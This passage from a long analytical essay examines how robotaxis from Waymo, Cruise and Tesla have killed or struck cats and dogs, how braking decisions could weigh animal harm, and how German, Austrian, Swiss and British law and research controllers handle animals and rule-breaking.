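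If Barna is right that the cars can see all the way round themselves, their software could infer that a cat was underneath without any new sensor. It would have to record that a cat went under the front bumper and that no cat has come out since. It would sometimes be wrong, for instance if a person crouching at the kerb blocked the view of a cat slipping out, and the car would wait for an animal that had gone. The car would need a way to end the wait, such as asking a remote employee to look at the video or asking the passengers to check.

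Robotaxis have also failed to detect people underneath them. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a woman pinned beneath it 20 feet at 7 miles an hour. She survived with broken arms and legs and a head injury, and California revoked Cruise's licence to operate. Cummings called KitKat's death "100 percent foreseeable" and said Waymo had not paid enough attention to the Cruise case. Even a company that thinks cats are worth little effort would have a strong reason to keep track of whatever goes under its cars, because it could be a person.

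Brigman's crouching was the other clue that something was wrong. According to Barna, the car pulled away once she had moved out of its path. It evidently followed a rule against hitting people, but it did not treat her crouching as a sign that something was under the bumper. Matthew Wansley, who studies automotive technology at the Cardozo School of Law, told the New York Times that Waymo's cars predict people's movements well and can follow a police officer's hand signals. Understanding why someone is peering under a car is much harder, he said, although people do that kind of thing all the time.

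A cruder rule might have been enough, such as making the car wait about ten seconds after anyone has crouched beside it, whatever the reason, and alert a remote employee. Pranksters could use this to hold up a taxi, but they can already do that by standing in front of one. Brigman wanted a way for people outside the car to communicate with it. She had thought of screaming or hitting a camera, but then froze. The only official remedy for a bystander was to scan a code on the car's exterior that led to a web page with contact details, which is far too slow when the car is about to move.

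Waymo expressed regret and promised to donate to an animal organisation. In the statements the two news outlets published in December, it announced no change to its sensors or software. Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission District on the city's Board of Supervisors, wanted voters to decide whether robotaxis could operate where they live. Cummings thought county-by-county bans would be a "bureaucratic nightmare", but she supported keeping robotaxis out of particular places, such as areas with many homeless encampments. Like the German night bans on robotic mowers, such a limit would protect animals, and people lying in the street, without the machine having to recognise them.

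### Dogs in the road

In May 2023 a Waymo car killed a small dog near a homeless encampment in San Francisco, Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*. Waymo called the collision "unavoidable" in its report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat*. About six weeks later a Cruise robotaxi hit a Labrador, which survived with injuries.

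Another Waymo car hit a dog at about 8 p.m. on Sunday, November 30, 2025, while carrying a family. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* quotes the company's statement that its vehicle "made contact with a small, unleashed dog in the roadway". The father guessed on Reddit that the dog weighed 20 to 30 pounds. Barna later confirmed that it had died.

An outsider can't tell from "unavoidable" and "made contact" what went wrong. The car may have failed to detect the dog, or detected something and classified it as debris, which better sensors or training could help prevent. It may instead have recognised the dog immediately but had no room to stop, in which case a perfect classifier would have made no difference. A car might also have recognised the dog in time to stop, but carried on because its planner gave the dog too little weight.

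An investigator could tell these apart from the car's records. The important entries would be the distance at which the software first registered an object, the category it assigned, the car's speed, and the moment when braking began. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Take a car at 13.4 metres per second, or 30 miles an hour, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s². It travels 4 metres during the delay and 11.2 metres while braking, so it needs about 15 metres to stop. A dog that runs out 30 metres ahead should be safe if the car detects it at once and brakes.

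If the dog appears from behind a parked van only 8 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 10.8 metres per second, or 24 miles an hour, when it reaches the dog. Braking cannot prevent the collision, but only because the car was travelling at 30 miles an hour past a van that could hide a dog. At 20 miles an hour, it would stop in less than 8 metres. A collision can therefore be unavoidable in the last second even though the car could have avoided it by slowing down during the previous half minute. A company that wanted to spare more dogs could lower its cars' speed beside rows of parked vehicles, though journeys would take longer.

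The car's behavior after the November collision is harder to excuse. The father wrote that it kept going while his wife and children screamed, and that he couldn't work out how to stop it. He doubted a human driver would have avoided the dog, but was sure one would have reacted differently to a bump followed by screaming. He suggested that the car should check on its passengers when it detects panic. Waymo phoned him the next day and promised to look in its data for anything that could have prevented the collision. Stopping also matters for an injured animal, because somebody has to take it to a vet.

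### When braking is worth the risk

David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, gave the Wall Street Journal a general description of how the company's cars respond to animals (Berk, 2024, *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*). For large animals, he said, Waymo gives priority to "reducing injury-causing potential" for humans by using avoidance manoeuvres. For small ones, such as chipmunks and birds, the software takes into account that braking or swerving for "some classes of foreign objects" can itself be dangerous.

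Both parts of this policy protect people, so someone who cared only about humans could accept it. The car avoids a moose because hitting one can kill the passengers, and it may not brake for a chipmunk because braking can hurt them. The policy is less clear about cats and dogs, which are too small to threaten the car much but matter a great deal to many people. Berk asks about porcupines, foxes and possible pets, but the article gives no answer from Waymo.

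Margines is right that braking has a cost, and a simple calculation shows how a planner could take it into account. Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a creature the car should spare, H the harm that hard braking would prevent if it is, and C the expected harm from the braking itself. Hard braking is justified when

p × H > C

Suppose that braking hard in moderate traffic carries a one in a thousand chance of a crash with a severity of 2,000, so the expected harm of braking, C, is 2. If killing a pet has a severity of 100, the car should brake whenever p is above 0.02, even for a shape that is 97 per cent likely to be a plastic bag and 3 per cent likely to be a cat. If killing an ant has a severity of 0.001, the car should never brake hard for one, because even when p is 1, braking prevents only a two-thousandth of the harm it risks. These numbers are invented to illustrate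 the method.

The threshold changes with the traffic. On an empty road, C might be 0.1, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a cat would be enough to justify braking hard. With a lorry close behind, C might be 150, and the car should not brake hard even if it is certain to hit a cat. A hard constraint against hitting pets would make it brake anyway and put its passengers at risk. This is the main argument for weighing the rule about pets against human safety when the two compete, instead of making it a hard constraint.

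When the classifier cannot identify a shape with confidence, the car should add the expected harms of hitting each thing the shape might be. Suppose the shape has a 1 per cent chance of being a cat and a 0.1 per cent chance of being a small child, and that killing a child has a severity of 10,000. The cat contributes 1 to the expected harm and the child contributes 10. The total of 11 is well above 2, so the car should brake, although the cat alone would not have justified braking.

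H is the harm that braking prevents, which is often less than the whole harm of the collision. For the dog 8 metres ahead, braking only lowers the impact speed from 30 to 24 miles an hour. If that reduces the expected harm by 10 rather than 100, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.2. When the car detects the animal early, braking prevents much more harm and can be gentle. A light touch on the brakes might have a C of 0.05, which makes it worthwhile at a 0.05 per cent chance of a pet. It also gives the sensors more time to identify the object.

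KitKat's case looks very different from a dog running into traffic, because the car was stationary and could have waited. If a ten-second delay counts as a harm of 0.01 and a cat's death as 100, waiting was better at any chance above one in ten thousand that a cat was still underneath. Driving off would have been wrong at any plausible value for a cat's life. If Cummings is correct, the planner never compared the risk to the cat with the delay, because the software no longer estimated any chance that a cat was there.

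The formula doesn't specify who chooses H. A company that counts only the owner's grief will set H much lower for a fox or a stray cat than for a pet. Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for defending animals, told Berk that the goal should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman. He worries that programmers will favour humans and their pets, though he would prefer that compromise to no concern for animals at all. He also thinks the market shouldn't decide alone, and that experts and regulators should provide guidance. Passengers are poorly placed to guide the choice, since they can't see H and usually don't own the animal.

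### Tesla and the grey kittens

All these calculations assume that the car has detected something. In October 2026 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said the company's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, closed each night mainly because pets are hard to see in the dark. The service had just moved its closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark," Musk wrote in a post quoted in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026).

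When the service opened in June 2025, it offered rides until midnight. According to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026), a post on a seller's blog, it began running until 2 a.m. in September 2025, and Tesla cut the hours in August 2026 without a formal explanation. Basenor thought the most likely reason was that Tesla still needed people to monitor the cars late at night. Musk gave his explanation about two months after the cut, so pets may be only part of the reason.

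Closing at night is a cautious way to follow a harm-avoidance rule, like a night ban on mowers, though the company imposed this limit on itself. Tesla could also have made its cars drive more slowly. If the cameras pick out a grey kitten only 10 metres away, a car with the same brakes and delay as before can stop in time at up to about 23 miles an hour. That speed would be tolerable on a side street but dangerous on a fast road, where other drivers would come up behind the car.

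Tesla's critics say the company created its own sensor problem. A camera relies on reflected light and contrast with the background, and a grey animal on a grey road at night provides little of either. Lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, so it measures distance and shape equally well by day and by night. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox use radar and lidar alongside cameras (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, reports that Waymo's latest cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and that the company's fleet of roughly 4,000 runs around the clock. Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and has never sold a car with lidar.

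Musk called lidar a "fool's errand" in 2019 and has since argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe because the software has to handle conflicting sensor readings. He thinks cameras are enough. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, he wrote in October that ordinary cameras can see very well in the dark if AI analyses the light at the level of individual photons. The same report says that Tesla's manual warns that the cameras are less accurate on unlit roads, and that the US road safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's camera system detects hazards in poor visibility.

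For a kitten on a dark road, the critics of driving without lidar have the better argument. Disagreement between sensors is a real difficulty, but engineers can program a car to slow down when its lidar detects an object that its cameras miss. A car without lidar gets no such warning. Even with lidar, a kitten 20 centimetres tall spans less than a quarter of a degree at 50 metres, so if the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, only one or two would hit it. That may be enough to show that something is there, but not that it is a kitten. At 15 metres, three or four beams would hit it, but the car would have only just enough room to stop.

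Musk replied to the criticism by attacking Waymo's record and promoting an update to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals at night, as Price (2026) reported on 12 October in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*. Waymo's cars have killed pets despite having lidar, but KitKat's death is little evidence of lidar's value either way, since he was below all the sensors. In September 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin also hit a dog that had run into the road, though the dog ran off, apparently unhurt. Tesla's robotaxis have had far fewer chances to hit animals, having driven just over 380,000 miles by July 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026).

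Tesla then extended its hours. By 17 October, the Austin service ran until midnight with a fleet of 300 purpose-built Cybercabs (Rockweew, 2026, *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin*). Six days later, it ran until 1 a.m. and covered the city's racing circuit in time for the Formula 1 Grand Prix (Rockweew, 2026, *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had predicted in September that the service would run around the clock in about a month, but it did not yet do so. The longer hours suggest that Tesla trusted its update, but the company also earns more when its cars run longer. A better test of the update would be to put dummy animals of different colours on unlit roads and publish how far away the cars detect them.

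### Are robotaxis worse than human drivers?

Human drivers kill far more animals in San Francisco than robotaxis do. In The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), a spokeswoman for the city's animal control agency put the number at hundreds a year, though the city doesn't keep a count. About three weeks after KitKat's death, the agency's cooler held 12 dead cats that had probably been hit by cars, and none of them seems to have made the news. Across the United States, drivers probably hit more than a million animals a year.

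These totals show that KitKat's death was unusual only because a robotaxi caused it. They don't show whether robotaxis or human drivers are safer for animals, because people also drive far more miles. Suppose human drivers kill 300 animals a year in the city. If robotaxis drove 1 per cent of all the miles there and were as dangerous as people, they would kill about three, so the two known deaths from the autumn of 2025 would be unremarkable. If they drove 5 per cent of the miles and were equally dangerous, they would kill about 16, and two deaths would be far fewer than expected.

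Even with the right mileage, two deaths are too few for a firm conclusion. A fleet that kills an average of five animals a year will kill two or fewer in about one year out of eight, and a fleet that averages one will kill two or more in about one year out of four. Both counts are also incomplete, but in different ways, because any pet that a robotaxi kills is now likely to be reported in the news, while most animals that people run over never appear in any record. Neither count would include many rats or pigeons.

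Waymo points to its own peer-reviewed study, which reports 91 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The cars don't drink, text or get tired, which should help animals too. But a system can be excellent at avoiding adults and other cars and still be poor at noticing a cat, so we can't assume the figure applies to animals. A fair comparison would need robotaxis and human-driven cars with cameras to record every animal they hit on the same streets, with its size and the time of day.

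A human driver might not have seen KitKat go under the bumper, but would probably have noticed Brigman kneeling in front of the car, and she could have shouted to the driver through the window. For the dog hit in November, even the passenger wasn't sure a human would have done better before the impact. Robotaxis have one advantage after such a death, which is that Waymo could teach its whole fleet to wait when a cat has gone under a car and not come out. A human driver who runs over a cat may be more careful in future, but other drivers learn nothing from it.

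## German law on animals in the road and on breaking traffic rules

A human driver in Germany who brakes hard to save an animal may have to bear part of the cost if another car hits hers from behind. Section 4 of the road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. But it also forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a "compelling reason", and courts have had to decide whether saving an animal is one.

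### Braking for a fox, a cat or a dog

In April 2021 a woman in Bavaria noticed a fox beside the road, slowed down, and then braked to a stop to avoid running it over. The car behind hit hers. She put her loss at 9,103.78 euros, and the other side's insurer paid two thirds of it. She sued for the rest and lost in a local court (AG Pfaffenhofen, *Endurteil v. 16.09.2022*, 2022).

The court reasoned that the ban on hard braking is there to prevent rear-end collisions and the injuries and damage they cause, so a reason is compelling only if the braking protects something worth at least as much. It held that a car ranks above a small animal, so a driver may spare a small animal that poses no danger to her or her car only if she can do so without making the traffic less safe. By the same test, she could presumably brake hard for a deer or a wild boar, because hitting one can injure the people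 in the car.

The woman said the fox never went onto the road. Two witnesses had seen it run across, but the court relied on her account, which gave her even less reason to stop. The driver behind had told the police that she herself was too close and not paying attention. In court she said only that she had perhaps kept too little distance, and the judge treated this as a guess based on the crash. The court wanted an expert to reconstruct the accident, but the claimant refused to advance the cost, so there was no proof that the gap was too short and the court could not count it against the other side. The court decided only that the claimant could claim two thirds at most, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would divide the blame if the driver behind had clearly been too close.

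In an Austrian case on the legal website JUSLINE, a driver braked abruptly for a cat, and the driver behind reacted much later than the one second considered reasonable. The judgment's reasoning puts far more of the blame on the driver behind, but still treats the braking as a breach of Austrian law, which allows sudden and surprising braking only if traffic safety requires it.

Austria's supreme court, the OGH, had already ruled on cats in *2 Ob 13/78* (1978), holding that a driver must in some circumstances run over a small animal rather than brake fully and risk a rear-end collision. A year later the court accepted braking for a dog, because a dog is not a small animal. Taken literally, this distinction protects a chihuahua but not a cat twice its weight. A test based on danger to the car would treat the two alike, and a classifier would not have to tell a small dog from a fox at 40 metres.

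Swiss judges were more lenient toward drivers who brake for animals. In *BGE 115 IV 248* (1989), a criminal appeal, the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland held that Swiss law forbids only unnecessary sudden stops. Animals that suddenly appear on the road create a danger, so drivers may brake for them, even abruptly. The court added that a driver does not, in principle, have to expect the person behind to be inattentive. The two cases differ partly in their facts, since the Bavarian fox was beside the road by the driver's own account. But the Swiss court also puts more responsibility on the driver behind, while the Bavarian court expects the driver in front to allow for a car following too closely.

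A robotaxi's planner would need different settings in the two countries. With the invented numbers used earlier for braking in moderate traffic, a car should brake hard for anything with more than a 2 per cent chance of being a pet. The Bavarian court's ranking doesn't allow that calculation for a small animal, because traffic safety comes first however likely the shape is to be a cat. The court did not say how small a risk to traffic can be ignored. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash counts, the car could hardly ever brake hard for a cat when there is traffic behind the car.

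An automated car could measure the gap behind it, which human drivers mostly guess from a glance in the mirror. If two cars travelling at 50 kilometres an hour brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. With a reaction time of one second, that is about 14 metres. A planner could therefore follow the Bavarian ranking and still save some foxes by braking hard when the car behind is 40 metres back and gently when it is 10 metres back.

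### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority when a car cannot avoid all harm. It requires programmers, as far as technically possible, to make the car accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 prohibits the car from choosing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable under the rule.

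Rule 7 seems to put preventing even a minor human injury ahead of saving an animal's life, because a bruise is an injury and the rule has no threshold of severity. Many people would accept a bruise to save a dog, at least if the bruise were their own. The rule is also unclear about risk. Hard braking can cause whiplash, so a car that had to prevent every chance of injury would never brake hard for an animal while carrying anyone. If only likely injuries count, somebody has to decide how likely they must be. The rule also doesn't rank animals against property, so it doesn't settle whether a car should hit a horse or a parked van when neither collision would hurt a person.

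Under Rule 9, a programmer filling in the cost tables described earlier may not give a child's death a higher severity than an adult's, although many people would want to. The car may presumably still use signs of age to predict movement. It can slow down near a child on the pavement because a child is more likely to run into the road, without valuing the child's life above anyone else's.

### What the law requires of a driverless car

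In 2021 the German parliament added rules for driverless cars to the Road Traffic Act, whose current text is the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The rules apply only in areas that an authority has approved. Section 1e requires the car's equipment to be able to drive by itself in the approved area and obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers. The car must also have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm.

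If the car cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, the system must weigh their importance, ranking human life highest. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. In a memorandum, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*, the government said these clauses put the commission's findings into law. It based them on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and of life and physical integrity. It chose a general rule because any list of particular dilemmas would have gaps.

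The Act is looser than rule 7 in one respect, because it gives the highest priority only to human life, while rule 7 also covers injuries. Section 1e does not mention animals. The system must therefore consider the "importance" of both preventing a person's bruise and sparing a dog's life, but the Act does not say how to weigh them. The Pfaffenhofen court ranked a car above a fox, which gives manufacturers some guidance, but the ruling covers only small animals and comes from a local court.

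Animals appear in the subordinate regulation on how a car gets its permit, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). To avoid collisions, the car must detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects around it, as far as the state of the art allows. It must then predict how each will move, weigh the risks to all the interests affected, and make a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving.

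This wording sets no minimum size, so it covers ants as well as horses. In practice, which animals benefit depends on the state of the art, and that should change as sensors improve. The regulation also leaves unclear whether a car's surroundings include the road beneath it, which would have mattered for the cat under the Waymo car in San Francisco.

An annex to the same regulation sets weaker requirements for animals than for people. The car must give the highest priority to the safety of its passengers, other road users and bystanders. It must avoid colliding with people outside whenever it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody, and it may not put its passengers' lives ahead of theirs. For animals, the car must only detect them and weigh the risk. It has no similar duty to avoid hitting them, so a car that detects a hedgehog, compares the risks and drives on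 could comply.

The regulation also says that, in normal operation, a shuttle bus with standing or unbelted passengers may not accelerate at more than 2.4 m/s² in any horizontal direction, which presumably includes braking. From 30 kilometres an hour, it needs about 14.5 metres to stop at that rate, compared with 4.3 metres at the 8 m/s² of hard braking, so a cat that runs out 10 metres ahead will probably be hit unless it gets out of the way. Manufacturers may exceed the limit depending on the danger to passengers and others, for example if everyone on board is belted in.

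Some of the Act's other requirements would help after a collision with a pet. Passengers must be able to deactivate the car at any time, and it must then bring itself to a safe stop. The father whose robotaxi kept going after it hit a dog in San Francisco couldn't work out how to stop it. The car's keeper must also store data about accidents and near-accidents, and people who need the data for a legal claim, probably including a pet's owner, can demand it. The Act's list covers speed, acceleration and any safety system that intervened, but not the animal's classification. An owner could therefore learn when the car braked, but perhaps not whether it had misclassified the animal.

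### A blocked lane beside a solid line

Human drivers sometimes break a minor traffic rule because following it would be silly. The government's memorandum gives the example of an obstacle blocking one lane of a two-lane road with a solid center line. Drivers check for oncoming traffic and then pass the obstacle, although crossing the line is forbidden. A driverless car that always obeyed the line would wait behind the obstacle until somebody removed it.

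The Act deals with this through a technical supervisor, a person who does not watch the car continuously but has to be available when it signals for help. Suppose a van has broken down in the car's lane and continuing would break traffic law. The car must then enter a minimal risk condition, which means stopping in the safest possible place and switching on its hazard lights. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as passing the van on the left, and sends the supervisor data about the scene. If the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic, the supervisor has to approve it. The car then drives round the van by itself.

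The memorandum also suggests that a supervisor could let a car through a traffic light stuck on red, or let a car that has stopped on the hard shoulder drive slowly to the next lay-by so that its passengers can get out.

If the supervisor chooses a manoeuvre herself, the car must check it. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse and go into a minimal risk condition instead. Because this clause covers only danger to people, it would not make the car refuse an instruction to drive over a swan sitting in front of it, though the separate duty to detect animals and weigh the risk would still apply.

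This is an override rather than an exception. A trained person looks at each situation, so the lawmakers did not have to list every one in which crossing is sensible. Under the permit regulation, the supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as automotive or electrical engineering, a driving licence, and training from the manufacturer. The supervisor may use assistants with at least three years' experience in the motor or traffic field.

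Requiring a supervisor's approval takes time. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 meets two blocked lanes a day, and each approval takes a minute. The supervisors would spend more than 33 hours a day approving manoeuvres that human drivers make without approval. One supervisor may look after several cars, but if a storm brought down branches all over a city, many cars might wait in the road with their hazard lights flashing. Programming the car with a ranking of traffic rules, as in the rulebooks for self-driving cars, would avoid the wait, but nobody would check the individual case.

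Human approval also comes too late for an animal that runs into the road. The memorandum requires the car to handle brief disturbances alone while it is moving. If a child runs out, the annex requires the car to swerve when that is the only way to miss the child and endangers nobody else. It adds no condition about road markings, so a solid line with an empty lane beyond it should not stop the car from swerving. For a dog, only the general weighing of risks applies. A manufacturer would have to decide whether briefly crossing the line is justified, and the duty to stop when continuing would break traffic law does not clearly answer that.

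The authorities can bar a car from areas where it cannot follow the rules at all. According to the memorandum, areas with level crossings without barriers, or with adjoining farm and forest tracks, might be unsuitable. The restriction is meant to keep cars away from situations they can't handle, but it could also protect wild animals.

### Britain, the EU and the UN

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Under the Act, a car drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. It could therefore cross a solid line occasionally, whereas a car under German law must stop and ask. The German regulation sets a higher standard for overall safety, since manufacturers must use tests that can show the car is safer than vehicles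 driven by people, not just as safe as those driven carefully.

The British standard is easy to understand for a child in the road but less helpful for a cat. A careful driver would try not to hit the cat, but careful drivers probably disagree about how hard to brake with a lorry behind. British law has also distinguished between kinds of animal before. The Road Traffic Act 1988 required drivers to stop after hitting a dog, horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig or goat, but not a cat. That list tracks ownership and economic value more closely than the capacity to suffer. If the safety principles relied on it, they would give a goat more protection from robotaxis than a cat like KitKat.

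When Germany passed its rules in 2021, European type approval, the system for licensing new car models, was still based on the assumption that every car had a driver. The government therefore created a national permit. This was the only permit named in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act as amended in November 2023, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. By May 2026 parliament had added type approval under an EU regulation as an alternative.

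This may weaken the protection of animals. The German authority recognises a permit from another European country only if that country's requirements are equivalent to the German ones, including the duty to detect animals. The Act sets no such condition for EU type approval. The ranking of human life and the ban on weighing personal characteristics apply to every driverless car because they are in the Act. But the duty to detect animals is in the regulation for the national permit, so only the European rules on animals appear to apply to a car with EU approval.

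The UN has influenced German law mainly on human control. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic was written for vehicles with drivers. According to the German memorandum, a UN working group recommended in 2018 accepting driverless cars if a person inside or outside the vehicle can deactivate them. Germany created the technical supervisor partly to meet this condition, and it requires a named human being in that role because a company's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duty. The condition protects animals only if the person who can stop the car notices them.

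### Writing legal exceptions for a machine

A supervisor would have less to do if the car could recognise common exceptions itself. In 2023, Kumar Manas and Adrian Paschke proposed a way to write these exceptions down. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) explains that the method has a base rule and layers of exceptions above it. The base rule might be "do not cross a solid line", and the first exception might allow a car to cross it with caution to get past a stalled vehicle. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at each moment or in a certain order.

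For illustration, the combined rule could require the following at every moment:

crosses solid line → (stalled vehicle ahead ∧ oncoming lane clear ∧ speed below 20 km/h)

The arrow means "only if" and ∧ means "and". Software can check a planned path against this formula and, if the car crosses the line, record which exception applied. An investigator could then tell a justified crossing from an ordinary breach. A further layer could withdraw the permission, for example if a police officer is directing traffic.

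To write the formula, I had to express "with caution" as two conditions, a clear lane and a speed limit, and a court might disagree with both.

Other vague terms are easier to formalise because courts have already put numbers on them. German drivers learn that their following distance in metres should be half their speed in kilometres per hour, and researchers have used this rule of thumb to formalise the legal duty to keep a "sufficient" distance. At 50 kilometres per hour the distance is 25 metres, so a car 20 metres behind is 5 metres too close. A record of the distance between the cars could have settled the dispute over the gap in the Pfaffenhofen case.

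A formal exception has legal force only if the law contains it. If German law allowed drivers to cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle, doing so would not be a breach and the car would not need to stop and ask, but in the government's example it does. A manufacturer that programmed the exception anyway would be relying on its own reading of the law. The formula would still be useful to the supervisor, because the car could send it with the proposed manoeuvre and show which conditions were met.

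In another project, *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) translated the British Highway Code's rules about junctions into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can convert into a logic program. People and cars can then work from the same text. The researchers tested it in a small simulation with three roads, one junction with traffic lights and one with stop signs.

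In the simulation, a program called a monitor acts as a roadside camera and records a potential violation if a vehicle is moving at a red light. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission to enter the junction. If it did, as with an ambulance, the violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty. Otherwise, as with an ordinary car, the violation is punishable. Separating the two steps makes sense because a camera can record a vehicle crossing on red but often can't show why it crossed.

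However, the validator excuses a violation only if another rule already permits it. In the terms used earlier, it handles exceptions but not overrides. Sartor and colleagues mention a driver who escapes a speeding penalty because of a medical emergency, but their program would excuse that driver only if someone had already written a rule for medical emergencies. It would likewise penalise a car that rolled a metre past a red light to avoid crushing a dog, unless the rules already covered dogs.

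The simulation also assumes that the sensors are always right. A real validator would have to decide whether to accept a car's log of a dog in the road when the roadside camera shows only a car crossing on red. The Highway Code also includes advice to drivers to "take extra care", and the researchers accept that people know how to follow such advice but that a machine may need extra rules to interpret it.

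## A Stanford test car that sorts moral rules into constraints and costs

Under German law, a driverless car stuck behind a broken-down van at a solid line must stop and request a human supervisor's approval before crossing the line. Engineers at Stanford University tried to settle such questions in advance through the mathematics that steers the car. Chris Gerdes, a professor of mechanical engineering, and his doctoral student Sarah Thornton explained the approach in a book chapter, *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016). A journal article followed, *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017).

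Gerdes and Thornton's main idea is that engineers can build consequentialist theories, such as Moore's, into a controller as costs, and deontological (duty-based) theories, such as Kant's, as constraints. They think a car needs both.

### Collisions instead of harm

A car that used only costs would have to estimate how badly each possible crash would hurt everyone involved. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that its sensors could support such estimates, and they think the results could be perverse even if the sensors were good enough. In an example they borrow from Goodall, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would penalise helmet use by picking the rider with a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive.

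Engineers can't solve the problem just by giving collisions an enormous cost. If hitting a pedestrian costs a million times as much as turning the wheel sharply, the calculation can become unstable and produce sudden, extreme steering. It is also simpler to write down what the programmers actually mean, which is that the car should avoid the pedestrian however abruptly it has to steer. Gerdes and Thornton therefore propose rules modelled on Asimov's laws:

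1. An automated vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would conflict with the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would conflict with the first two rules.
4. It must obey traffic laws, unless obeying them would conflict with the rules above.

They doubt whether the last one should be a rule at all, for reasons that their experiments illustrate.

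Unlike Asimov's First Law, which forbids harm, these rules forbid collisions, so a car can follow them without a concept of injury. It only needs to sort objects into pedestrians and cyclists, vehicles, and everything else, which Gerdes and Thornton thought the sensors of the time could do, with some mistakes. But the car will sometimes do the wrong thing by a consequentialist's standards, such as wrecking two cars to save a pedestrian from a bruise. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept this in rare crashes for the sake of a clear rule that puts human life first.

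Animals fall under "any other object", so a dog ranks the same as a traffic cone. If the car must hit either a dog or an empty parked car, it should hit the dog, which matches the Bavarian court's ranking of the fox. But avoiding any object comes before obeying traffic law, so the car could cross a double yellow line to miss a dog or a cone.

### Planning a few seconds ahead

Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes a steering controller based on model predictive control. This method plans a short way ahead and keeps replanning:

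1. The computer reads the car's position and speed and the positions of any obstacles.
2. Using a model of how the car moves, it predicts where a series of steering commands would take the car over the next few seconds.
3. It scores the possible series and finds the one with the lowest cost that breaks no constraint.
4. It carries out only the first command in that series, then takes new measurements and starts again.

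The car throws away most of each plan because predictions get worse the further ahead they go, and a dog that was behind a van during one calculation may be in the road by the next.

Gerdes and Thornton give a simple cost function with one term for straying from the intended path and another for jerky steering. Adding a lane boundary that the car may cross at a price gives:

minimise C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)| + C₃ Σ s(i)

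subject to y(i) ≤ L + s(i) and s(i) ≥ 0

Here i is the number of each moment in the prediction, e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path, and δ(i) is its steering angle. L is the position of the line, and y(i) is how far the car's left side reaches towards it. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are weights that the programmers choose. The slack variable, s(i), is how far the car is over the line.

If the programmers fix s(i) at zero, the line is a hard constraint. The calculation rejects any path that crosses it, however smooth the steering, and has no solution if every possible path crosses it. If they let s(i) vary, the calculation has a solution, but every metre over the line adds to the cost. With a very high C₃, the car crosses only when it has no permitted alternative, but with a low C₃ it may cross just to avoid a sharp turn, so the line works like an ordinary cost.

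Slack variables also let the programmers rank the collision rules by setting the largest penalty for hitting a pedestrian, a smaller one for hitting a vehicle and the smallest for hitting anything else. This only approximates a strict ranking like those in the rulebooks for self-driving cars, because a large enough breach of a lower rule can still outweigh a small breach of a higher one.

### Three ways past an obstacle

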